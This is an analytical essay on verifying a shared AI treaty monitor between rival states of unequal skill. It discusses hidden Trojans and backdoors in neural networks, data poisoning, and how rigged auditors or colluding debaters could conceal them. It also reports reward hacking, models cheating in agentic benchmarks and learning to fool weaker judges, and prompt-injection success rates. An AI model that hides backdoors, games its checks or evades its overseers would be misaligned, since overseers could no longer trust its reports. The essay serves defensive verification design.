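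Finding a Trojan can be much more informative than finding none. If even a weak inspector finds an input that makes the monitor ignore one side's missiles, anyone can run that input and see the result. The weaker party therefore has good reason to inspect, as long as it isn't reassured by finding nothing.

### Whether real builders could do this

The networks in these proofs are far from a working treaty monitor. The white-box results of 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers, but their design restrictions exclude most large models. Their experiment used small pictures of clothing. They also report that one of the 2022 Trojans gives its owner less power than an outsider could get without knowing the secret. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but only with scrambling techniques that are still far too slow for practical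 use.

The most common way to plant a Trojan also has a weakness. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied builders who plant one only by putting false labels on some of the training examples. The model has to learn the trigger condition from those examples, and a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. A condition too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no Trojan that worked for the attacker but defeated the defender.

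This is reassuring about a large class of Trojans, but an inspector may find it hard to use before an attack. The defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may be none until somebody has used it. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger condition from detecting that one exists. The proof does not cover builders who alter the weights directly or control the randomness in training.

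A rival state could do both, and it might need to succeed only once. Worst-case theorems are a better guide here than they are to everyday risks, because a rival may be trying to bring about the worst case. The theorems mean that an inspector can't assume enough effort would find every Trojan, though they don't establish that a state could hide an undetectable one in a large model today. The newer results already apply to deeper networks than the 2022 results did.

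The parties can make the worst case less bad by restricting the builder. The white-box Trojans of 2022 depend on the builder controlling the random numbers used in training, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate those numbers together and that the builder prove it ran a standard training procedure correctly. Joint construction with a shared seed has much the same effect. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their safeguards deal only with a builder who supplies computing power. If the builder also supplies the expertise, and so chooses the training procedure, they consider the problem much harder and leave it open.

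## When the less capable side builds the system

Two rivals could avoid depending on a more expert builder by having the weaker party build the shared system and the stronger party inspect it. The weaker party wouldn't have to fear a Trojan in a system it had built itself, and the stronger party would be well placed to find one. The stronger party could also keep its methods secret, since it wouldn't have to show its rival how to build anything.

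Having the less capable side build the system reduces the danger of Trojans but doesn't remove it. In the sandbagging experiment, a few people hid behaviour from inspectors of similar skill, and a weaker party could use a published method that it could not have invented. But if the stronger party's skill raises the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.85, a builder that would merely return to the race if caught can expect 57.5 from planting a Trojan, compared with 60 from honesty. Unintentional flaws cause the more serious problems.

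### Failures that nobody intended

Under Tomasik's payoffs, both sides need the system to have a 5 in 6 chance of working, and an inexperienced builder may be unable to build one that good. This matters least if trials expose the system's faults, as they would if a monitor mistook lorries for missile launchers.

A worse problem arises if the system passes its trials without following the specification. Suppose the builder trains a monitor by rewarding it whenever its missile count matches the one that human inspectors reported for the same base. The count at most bases rarely changes, so the monitor may learn to repeat last year's figure without using the photographs. It will score well until someone moves missiles into or out of a base. Researchers call this reward hacking: getting the reward without doing the task. An experienced builder would test for it with altered photographs, but a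 novice might take the high score as proof that the monitor works.

Newer AI may also outwit the system. Suppose the weaker party's models are four months behind the stronger party's, each inspection takes three months, and the parties replace the system once a year. Just before each replacement, the system will be 19 months behind the stronger party's newest AI. If the stronger party had built the system, it would still be 15 months behind. Most of the gap comes from updating only once a year, but the parties have good reason to update rarely, because every update could introduce a Trojan.

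### The inspector who says nothing

The stronger party may also find a flaw during its inspection and keep quiet. Suppose it notices that the monitor fails to detect missiles under a certain kind of netting. If it reports this, the builder repairs the monitor and each side gets 60 from the compromise. If it approves the monitor and waits until its rival has disarmed, it can hide missiles under netting and win everything, which is worth 100 to it and 0 to the builder. A Trojan would have given it the same result, but here it hasn't touched the code or the data, so the training record contains no evidence against it.

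Keeping quiet about the netting problem is also safer for the stronger party than planting a Trojan. The builder may call off the deal if it discovers a Trojan, but if it discovers the netting problem, it will probably assume that both sides missed it, repair it and carry on, so the stronger party still gets 60. Even if the builder has a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw in time, the stronger party can expect 72 on average from keeping quiet. By Avenhaus's rule, only certain discovery would deter the stronger party, because it gains 40 if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

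A more skilled inspector can therefore be worse for the builder. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the system contains an exploitable flaw. If the inspector would find half of such flaws and report none, the builder's expected payoff is 51, slightly more than it would get from the race. If the inspector would find 90 per cent and report none, the builder's expected payoff falls to about 44.

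Treaty monitoring has had at least one flaw of this sort. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity*, the mathematician Gustavus Simmons found that inspectors could manipulate a computer-based verification system to secretly transmit missile locations. If an inspector had found the flaw first, they would have had little reason to report it.

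The stronger party might report a flaw if the builder could exploit it too. But if whoever exploits it first wins everything, the stronger party still does better by staying silent unless the builder has more than a 40 per cent chance of being first, which is unlikely when the builder is less skilled. The builder can't easily compensate the stronger party for reporting, since reporting leaves that party 40 worse off and the deal is worth only 10 more to the builder than the race. Neutral experts would need less compensation because they have no use for the flaw. The agreement could also require every test result to go to both sides at once, though this wouldn't cover anything an engineer notices and doesn't write down.

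### How much builders differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how AI models behave when they work as agents. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios. Two Anthropic models cheated in 4.1 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest rates as 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

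Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

These figures measure how often finished products took shortcuts in Gray Swan's scenarios, not how often a state would fail to build a treaty monitor or how skilled each company is overall. Google made the model that cheated most, but its Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material it read. The range also depends on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured 13 models on different tasks and found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. It also compared two related DeepSeek models and found much more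 cheating in the one trained with more reinforcement learning. A treaty system would probably need a lot of reinforcement learning.

One side could directly manipulate a shared system by hiding instructions in its documents, since the system has to read documents from both sides. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A state could try far more than 15 times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have about a 79 per cent chance of compromising even the better model.

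Comparisons of general ability show smaller differences. Several companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how the engineer Sebastian Raschka looked for the earliest closed model to match each open-weight model's score. Most open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on Raschka's chosen index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

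Other tests give different gaps for the same model. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks, while CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind on its own set of benchmarks. All these comparisons use released models, so they miss any stronger ones the leaders keep private. They also compare some of the best builders in the world, and a state with no such company could be years behind. Nobody has measured how well any of these builders could make a system to a rival's specification.

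A weaker party could start from an open-weight model instead of training its own, but it couldn't check how that model was trained and would inherit any Trojan the original maker had hidden. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

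### Huawei's code and the British inspectors

Britain has tried something close to build-and-inspect with equipment for its telephone networks. In November 2010 the government and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei's British subsidiary owns the centre, but its staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examine Huawei's products and source code on behalf of the government and the network operators. An oversight board publishes a report each year. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

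The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the arrangement had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. In 2018 the board lowered its verdict to "limited assurance", which it repeated in the next two reports. The problem was Huawei's software engineering rather than a general weakness in the company, which was one of the world's largest telecommunications suppliers.

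The inspectors first had to show that the source code they were reading was the code running in the networks. They tried to do this by building each product from its source code and comparing the result with what Huawei had shipped. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had sent them only part of the code. By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, they had a repeatable build for one product, but no operator could install that version. Huawei's engineers had left old code on the machines that built the software, and some of their tools could produce different output from the same input.

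The code was also in a poor state. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies, but it seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Programmers had also redefined some functions so that code that appeared to call a safe function actually called an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

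The next year brought some improvement. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the inspectors had matched source code to finished software for eight builds, though only through a special project. But they found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei repaired these on time, but the repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. The inspectors also had to examine five versions of one 5G base station, because Huawei had supplied different ones to Britain's four operators.

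None of this was the inspectors' fault. In 2018, their staff of 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The board saw these findings as a sign that the arrangement was working, and said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects so well. But finding faults didn't make the builder competent. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reports that the board's 2021 review found "no overall improvement" in engineering quality over three years.

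The centre's rules also show how an inspector can control what a builder learns. The centre normally reports each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw is of national significance, the centre may delay giving Huawei the full details, as it did in 2019 so that British networks could protect themselves first. The NCSC knew of nobody who had exploited that year's flaws in Britain. A rival inspecting a shared system could delay its reports in the same way, and would have a motive to withhold the flaws from the builder permanently.

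### When a bug looks like a Trojan

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But the command that switched off protections is the sort of thing someone planting a Trojan might add, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether a given flaw in such untidy code was deliberate.

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the builder planted a Trojan, and then finds a flaw that would give an outsider control of the system. Suppose also that a Trojan would always look like this kind of flaw. If the builder is careful and would leave such a flaw by accident only 2 per cent of the time, the chance of a Trojan rises to about 96 per cent. If the builder is careless and would leave one by accident 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to about 32 per cent.

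Carelessness also protects a dishonest builder from punishment. If the inspector can't prove intent and only asks for a repair, a builder caught planting a Trojan still gets 60 from the compromise. Planting one is then worth 100 − 40*d*, which is more than 60 unless detection is certain. A weaker party could exploit this by keeping its work untidy on purpose.

The stronger party can protect itself by rejecting any system with an exploitable flaw, whatever caused it. But an honest builder with Huawei's engineering standards might never produce an acceptable system. It seems better to agree on working methods before building starts. The NCSC wanted Huawei to be able to trace every piece of finished software back to its source code and to the person who wrote it. This wouldn't make the code safe, as the board pointed out, but it would help an inspector find out who had introduced a flaw and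 when.

A trained network would make this harder still, since inspectors could at least read most of Huawei's code.

### Getting help, or attempting less

The stronger party can help a weaker builder by supplying code, training data or a starting model, but it then becomes one of the builders, and the weaker party has to check whatever it supplied for Trojans. Even advice carries some risk, since a recommended repair can introduce a new vulnerability. General teaching is safer, because the weaker party can check a textbook method against other sources and apply it without the stronger party knowing exactly where. But teaching is slow, and it shares knowledge that the stronger party may want to keep to itself.

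The two sides could instead give the system a narrower job, such as counting launchers at declared bases, and leave people to decide whether a new radar station breaches the treaty. A simpler system is easier to specify and test, but a deal that depends on it may be worth less. Suppose the full system would be worth 60 to each side and has an 80 per cent chance of working, the simpler one would be worth 55 and has a 95 per cent chance, and a failure is worth nothing. The full system is then worth 48 on average and the simpler one about 52, so if racing is worth 50, only the simpler system is better than racing. But its smaller gain leaves less room for error, because it has to work at least 91 per cent of the time to match racing, compared with 83 per cent for the full system.

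### Code that people can read

A more ambitious remedy is to build the system from plain code. Under one proposal, AI tools would write the code in small steps, people and other AI tools would review each change, and small neural networks would handle only limited tasks such as recognising shapes. An inspector could then read the rules the system uses to make decisions. Supporters cite the chess program Stockfish. In the years before it adopted a neural network in 2020, it became much stronger while its code stayed about the same length.

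Seeing is harder to program than chess. The supporters tried to recognise one kind of flower by combining small networks that detected parts such as petals. On a test where half the pictures showed the flower, their system was right about 76 per cent of the time. An ordinary small network was right 92 per cent of the time, so their system made about three times as many mistakes. This was an early prototype, and better coding tools might narrow the gap, but a treaty monitor would have to recognise much more than one flower.

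A capable system might also be too long to read. By one of the supporters' rough estimates, writing down everything a person learns in 20 years might take 100 million lines of code. An engineer who checked 100 lines an hour would need about 500 working years to check them all. AI reviewers could help, but the weaker party would have to trust those too. The AI that wrote the code would also probably be a neural network, and the best neural networks may belong to the stronger party.

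Even short, readable code can deceive reviewers, like the rigged warhead checkers that programmers wrote for the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sponsored. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges for Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* names Linus Åkesson as the winner. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson explains that the code had to pass a review and that its author had to be able to pass off the hidden behaviour as a bug. Entrants were trying to create the same doubt about intent that arose by accident for Huawei's inspectors.

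The contest shows that reviewers can miss a trick in a short program, but not how often they do, because the judges were choosing the best deception. An inspector with readable code can still test each part separately, trace a wrong answer to the lines that produced it, and compare every update with the previous version. The parties can also ban confusing features, for instance by requiring every loop to have a fixed limit that a simple program can check. Mathematical proofs can rule out some further faults, but only those the specification covers.

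Readable code would also help the stronger party find flaws that it could keep secret. The weaker party could publish the code so that outsiders might find the same flaws. Suppose the stronger party has a 27 per cent chance of finding an exploitable flaw and not reporting it, and ten outside reviewers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding that flaw and reporting it in time. Publishing the code then reduces the weaker party's risk from 27 per cent to about 9 per cent and raises the deal's value to it from 44 to about 54.

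## Ways for the less capable side to check a more capable one

When the stronger side builds the shared system, the weaker side has to judge work it can't fully follow, and the builder is unlikely to publish secrets that rivals could use. The weaker side can still get confidential help from more skilled outsiders, or demand evidence that is easier to check than the system itself.

### Neutral inspectors

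One proposal, called law-following AI, would have companies use only AI agents that refuse to break the law. In its main example, two leading AI companies agree to take basic safety measures and split the profits. Company X fears that Y's agent will secretly earn money and send it straight to Y's shareholders, where X can't claim it. Under the proposed contract, both companies use only law-following agents, and each may have a neutral inspector examine the other's agents and how it develops them. The inspector must keep what they learn confidential.

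A builder can open its training record to a neutral inspector more safely than to a rival. But confidentiality may prevent the weaker side from learning the reasons for the inspector's verdict, so it has to trust the inspector's skill and loyalty. One critic of the proposal objected that people who need inspections to keep them honest have a reason to subvert the inspections. Suppose a neutral inspector would find 85 per cent of Trojans, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the builder has bribed it. The detection rate is then 76.5 per cent, just below the 80 per cent needed to deter a builder whose only penalty if caught is a return to the race.

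Two independent inspectors of this kind would find about 94 per cent. The parties could also draw the inspectors by lot from a long list after the builder has fixed the weights, so the builder wouldn't know whom to bribe. Neither step helps if no one on the list is skilled enough to find the Trojan.

### A go-between that both sides trust

If no inspector is neutral, an ally can take the role. Leskelä gives the example of three AI agents. A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a history together. A and C don't trust each other, but they can confirm their agreements through B. Among states, B might be a country that is allied with the weaker party and has worked with the builder for years. B doesn't need to be smarter than A overall, because its different experience may let it notice details that A misses.

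Trust weakens with each link in a chain. If each link independently gives a correct report 90 per cent of the time, two links are both right 81 per cent of the time, and all four links in a longer chain are right only 66 per cent of the time. Leskelä considers the approach a rough sketch, and warns that differences in competence, even local blind spots, might let an agent hide its intentions.

A go-between can also take a share of the gains from a compromise. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a rule from game theory that gives a larger share to players who connect others. In Tomasik's example, the compromise gains the two factions 20 in total. If they can reach it only through the go-between B, the rule gives each of the three about 6.7. Each faction then ends up with 56.7 instead of 60, and the highest risk of a Trojan that an inspector should accept falls from 17 to 12 per cent. If a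 second go-between could do the same job, each go-between would get only 1.7, and the factions would keep 8.3 each. The weaker party therefore has reason to cultivate more than one go-between, both for security and to keep more of the gains.

### AI auditors, and who supplies them

A weaker party that lacks experts might use an AI model to inspect the system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. In the game closest to an inspection, one model hid a backdoor in a short program and another tried to spot it. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of 11. They calculated that a model overseeing another 400 points above it in general ability would succeed 10.0 per cent of the time in the backdoor game, compared with 51.7 per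 cent in a debate.

The backdoors were simple enough that people often found them obvious, so real ones could be harder to detect. But the stronger models were better only at writing a backdoor that worked, not at concealing it, so a rival's lead in general ability might matter less than the 10 per cent suggests.

Overseers can also work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so a chain beats a single check only when the task makes checking easier than hiding. If the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the trusted one and the task favours neither side, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of two 200-point steps succeeds 6 per cent of the time. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, those rates rise to 50 per cent for the single check and 58 per cent for the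 chain.

The weaker party's rival may make the only auditor capable of inspecting the shared system. If the rival had planted a Trojan in the system, it would also rig the auditor to overlook it. The weaker party would therefore have to inspect the auditor first. It might need a better auditor from the same rival to do that, and it would have to inspect that one too.

Testing the auditor on Trojans the weaker party made itself doesn't end this regress, because a rigged auditor could find all of those and miss only Trojans that carry the builder's secret mark. Suppose the builder has rigged both the system and the auditor, and the weaker party's own tools find 30 per cent of Trojans in either. The weaker party then has a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, however good the auditor would be if it weren't rigged.

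The regress ends if the weaker party can get an auditor that the builder had no chance to rig for this purpose. It could use a model released before anyone proposed the shared system, for much the same reason that a 1970s processor is attractive in a warhead detector. Such a model would be out of date, though perhaps not by much. The weaker party could also use auditors from two rival suppliers. It can safely use the builder's own auditor to look for faults if it counts only those it can reproduce and gives a clean report no weight.

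### Examining a secret inside a sealed machine

Inventors face a problem much like the builder's. Buyers won't pay for an invention they can't examine, but inventors who expect to go unpaid after revealing their work keep it secret. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find a ship's longitude at sea. Once he had revealed his clock, the officials in charge of the longitude prize had little incentive to pay, and he waited about forty years for the reward.

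Stephenson and colleagues propose sending AI agents to examine the invention inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed so that nobody outside can read what happens in it. The sale has four steps:

1. The inventor gives the secret to its agent, and the buyer gives its own agent a spending limit.
2. Inside the sealed machine, the inventor's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole invention, and they bargain over the price.
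3. If both agents accept, the machine releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor.
4. If either agent refuses, the machine deletes the whole session, including what the buyer's agent has learned.

In the model, an invention worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 without it sells for 70, because the two sides split the extra 60 equally.

A builder and an inspector could use the same kind of machine. The builder would load the weights and the full training record, and the inspector's agent would bring its secret tests. The machine would release only "accept" or "reject". Since a one-word verdict can reveal almost nothing about the builder's methods, the builder would lose its best excuse for withholding the record. The inspector wouldn't have to show the builder its tests.

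The inspector's agent would also see the whole system, not just the properties someone had thought to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who knows only that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, and who expects a forklift but receives an elephant. A weaker party is especially likely to make this mistake because it knows less about which questions matter.

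But an agent that would miss a Trojan outside the sealed machine will also miss it inside, and the builder could hide instructions in the training record to mislead it. Mistakes also do more harm here than in a sale. Stephenson and colleagues show that a spending limit keeps a trade worthwhile even when agents make fairly large errors, but if an inspector's agent wrongly accepts a system, its side can lose everything, and no spending limit prevents that. If the agent reports only "reject", an honest builder doesn't learn what to correct. The parties could let the agent release one short example of a failure, after the builder's own agent has confirmed that it contains no secrets.

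The machine has to be secure. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If each break-in has an independent probability *p* of discovery, and any discovery brings each conspirator a penalty *C*, the arrangement is safe for secrets worth up to *k*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]*C*/(1 − *p*)^*k*. With an even chance of discovery, that limit is *C* for one provider and 21*C* for three. This works for companies that a court can punish, but a state that expects to win the race by stealing the secret has much less to fear, so rivals would still need jointly guarded buildings and secure enclosures.

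### Why a weak checker can verify a strong prover

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that no human could teach the Go program AlphaZero which move to make, but it is easy to tell who has won a finished game. Interactive proofs extend this advantage to much harder problems. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions. The procedure must accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, almost always reject false ones.

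In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed interactive proofs for tasks that depend partly on human judgement. In a simplified version of their idea applied to a treaty monitor, the stronger party might claim that the monitor gave the right verdict in at least 95,000 of 100,000 past disputes. The weaker party's lawyers can judge any one dispute, but they don't have time to judge them all.

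1. The stronger party lists every dispute with the monitor's verdict and the correct one, and fixes the list by publishing its hash.
2. The weaker party's computer confirms that the monitor reproduces the listed verdicts and that they match the correct ones in at least 95,000 cases. If this step were too much work, the stronger party could supply a further proof of it.
3. The weaker party now picks 100 disputes at random.
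4. Its lawyers judge those 100 themselves, and reject the claim if the list gives the wrong answer for any of them.

If the monitor was really right in only 90,000 disputes, the stronger party must have falsified at least 5,000 entries. The chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The stronger party may understand AI far better than the lawyers, but that doesn't help it guess which entries they will check.

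The method works only if a few wrong entries can't change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind works for every calculation that relies on outside judgements, because if one wrong answer can change the result, the verifier has to check them all. A Trojan is this kind of fault. If the only false entry is the one containing the trigger, 100 checks have a one-in-1,000 chance of including it. The method can therefore give good evidence that the monitor is competent, but very little evidence that it has no Trojan.

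Lawyers and others who carry out checks can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates are 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim passes a round at most 40 per cent of the time, and a true one at least 90 per cent. If mistakes in different rounds are independent, requiring ten passes out of ten could reject up to about 65 per cent of true claims. Requiring seven out of ten would reject up to about 1 per cent of true claims and accept up to about 5 per cent of false ones.

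### Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. If one AI knows where the other's argument is false, it can point the judge to the error. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, a judge can check a calculation this way with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the calculation is. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time.

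*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a certain function gives the wrong result. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a software library. The first cites the library's manual, and the second replies that the installed version is different from the one the manual describes. The judge then only has to look up the version number, and doesn't need to understand the program.

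A dishonest debater can defeat this method by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. Its opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it, much like an inspector who suspects an undetectable Trojan. The 2025 paper proposes a remedy in which the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and the estimator, Bob, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then has to name a part where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and Bob wins.

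This puts the burden of proof on the side making the claim, which suits a weaker party checking it. But the side making the claim can lose even when the claim is true, if its argument depends on very small changes in the probabilities. An error in the original definition of this condition undermined the main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. Under the corrected rules, an honest builder would still lose the deal if it couldn't find an argument for its system that avoids this dependence.

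Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. Between rivals, the debaters may not be equally able, and both may be untruthful. If the stronger party supplies both models, the models could stage a disagreement over something harmless and never mention the Trojan. If the weaker party supplies the critic, the critic may be too weak to find anything. The best critic would probably come from a third party that is about as skilled as the builder and would benefit from exposing the builder.

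A critic can help a weaker judge, but not always. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments that paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In one pair, the judge could solve 12.5 per cent of the puzzles on its own and the debater 62.5 per cent. On a score that counts both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no real difference in the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

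Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But when critics could write without a length limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit them to 150 words or fewer, which also kept them from explaining complicated faults.

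In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between true and false claims about unfamiliar technology. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the subject.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A group of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
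| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance, but the other AI judges also showed no consistent gain. People who questioned a single AI defending one answer didn't improve either, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. They were in a similar position to a weaker party that hears only the builder's explanation.

Even in the best human result, a third of verdicts were wrong. If a group were right 65 per cent of the time about both rigged and honest systems, a favourable verdict would lower the suspected chance of rigging from 30 to 19 per cent, still slightly above the limit for accepting the system. Panels of seven AI judges drawn from a pool of five models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent by discussing a debate among themselves, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. A weaker party that uses AI judges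 should therefore get them from several makers.

### Proofs that a machine checks and people don't understand

Mathematicians can now check some claims without judging the argument themselves. They write the claim and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a fairly small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how clever or honest the author was.

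In autumn 2026 AI companies released many such proofs that people could hardly follow. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for fluid flow, came with a dense 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believed the proof but learned very little from it. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. Five physicists checked whether the Lean code matched the problem and said in November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose version.

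Ideally, a weaker party would write down the property it wants a shared system to have, and the stronger party would have to prove that the system has it. Lean's package registry offers a tool for this called Comparator. It takes the agreed statement in one file and the proof in another, and checks that the proof establishes the statement using only assumptions both sides have allowed. It can also run a second kernel, a sensible precaution because the main one turned out to have a bug in 2026. A party can write its own kernel and try it on the public tests in Lean's Kernel Arena. One independently written checker runs only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original.

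Checking can still take a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the job needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker also ran the code in isolation, since code written by an AI could in theory delete files. A state checking a rival's proof should be at least as careful.

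The weakest point is the statement being proved. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass without exposing the mistake. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a hurried reader might have assumed so.

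The Yang–Mills proof led to a dispute of this kind. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog at Columbia University, objects that the prize committee's description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI's model proved, unless the solver also establishes certain further properties. This objection could hold even if every step in the roughly one million lines of code is correct, because it concerns what the proof establishes, which no kernel can settle.

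A builder's explanation of a proof can also differ from the proof itself. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a different solution. An inspector in this position should rely on the statement that Lean's kernel has checked and ignore the builder's account of why it is true.

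All this works because mathematicians can define their terms exactly. Two rivals could prove that the monitor's software never deletes a sensor reading, or that only an order signed by both sides can switch it off. They might also prove that exchanging the two states' names in a case file never changes the verdict. But a Trojan triggered by the shape of one state's silos would pass that test, because exchanging the names doesn't change the pictures. To rule it out, the parties would need a formal definition of a correct verdict for every picture, and with such a definition they would have little need for a neural network to interpret the treaty. Nobody can yet formally define when a new radar station counts as a "substantial" enlargement of a base.

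### What each remedy asks of the weaker party

| Remedy | What the weaker party needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral inspectors or a go-between | Sound judgement of other people's skill and loyalty | The builder bribes them, or they lack the skill |
| AI auditor | A capable model that the builder couldn't have rigged | It reports nothing because it is weak or disloyal |
| Sealed machine | A capable agent, and hardware that both sides accept | The agent misses the Trojan, or someone breaks into the machine |
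| Interactive proof | Random choices, and the ability to judge single cases | The fault appears in only one rare case |
| Debate | A judge who checks objections, and an able critic with no loyalty to the builder | The critic can't find the flaw or keeps quiet about it |
| Machine-checked proof | An exact statement of what it wants, and its own checker | The statement leaves out what matters |

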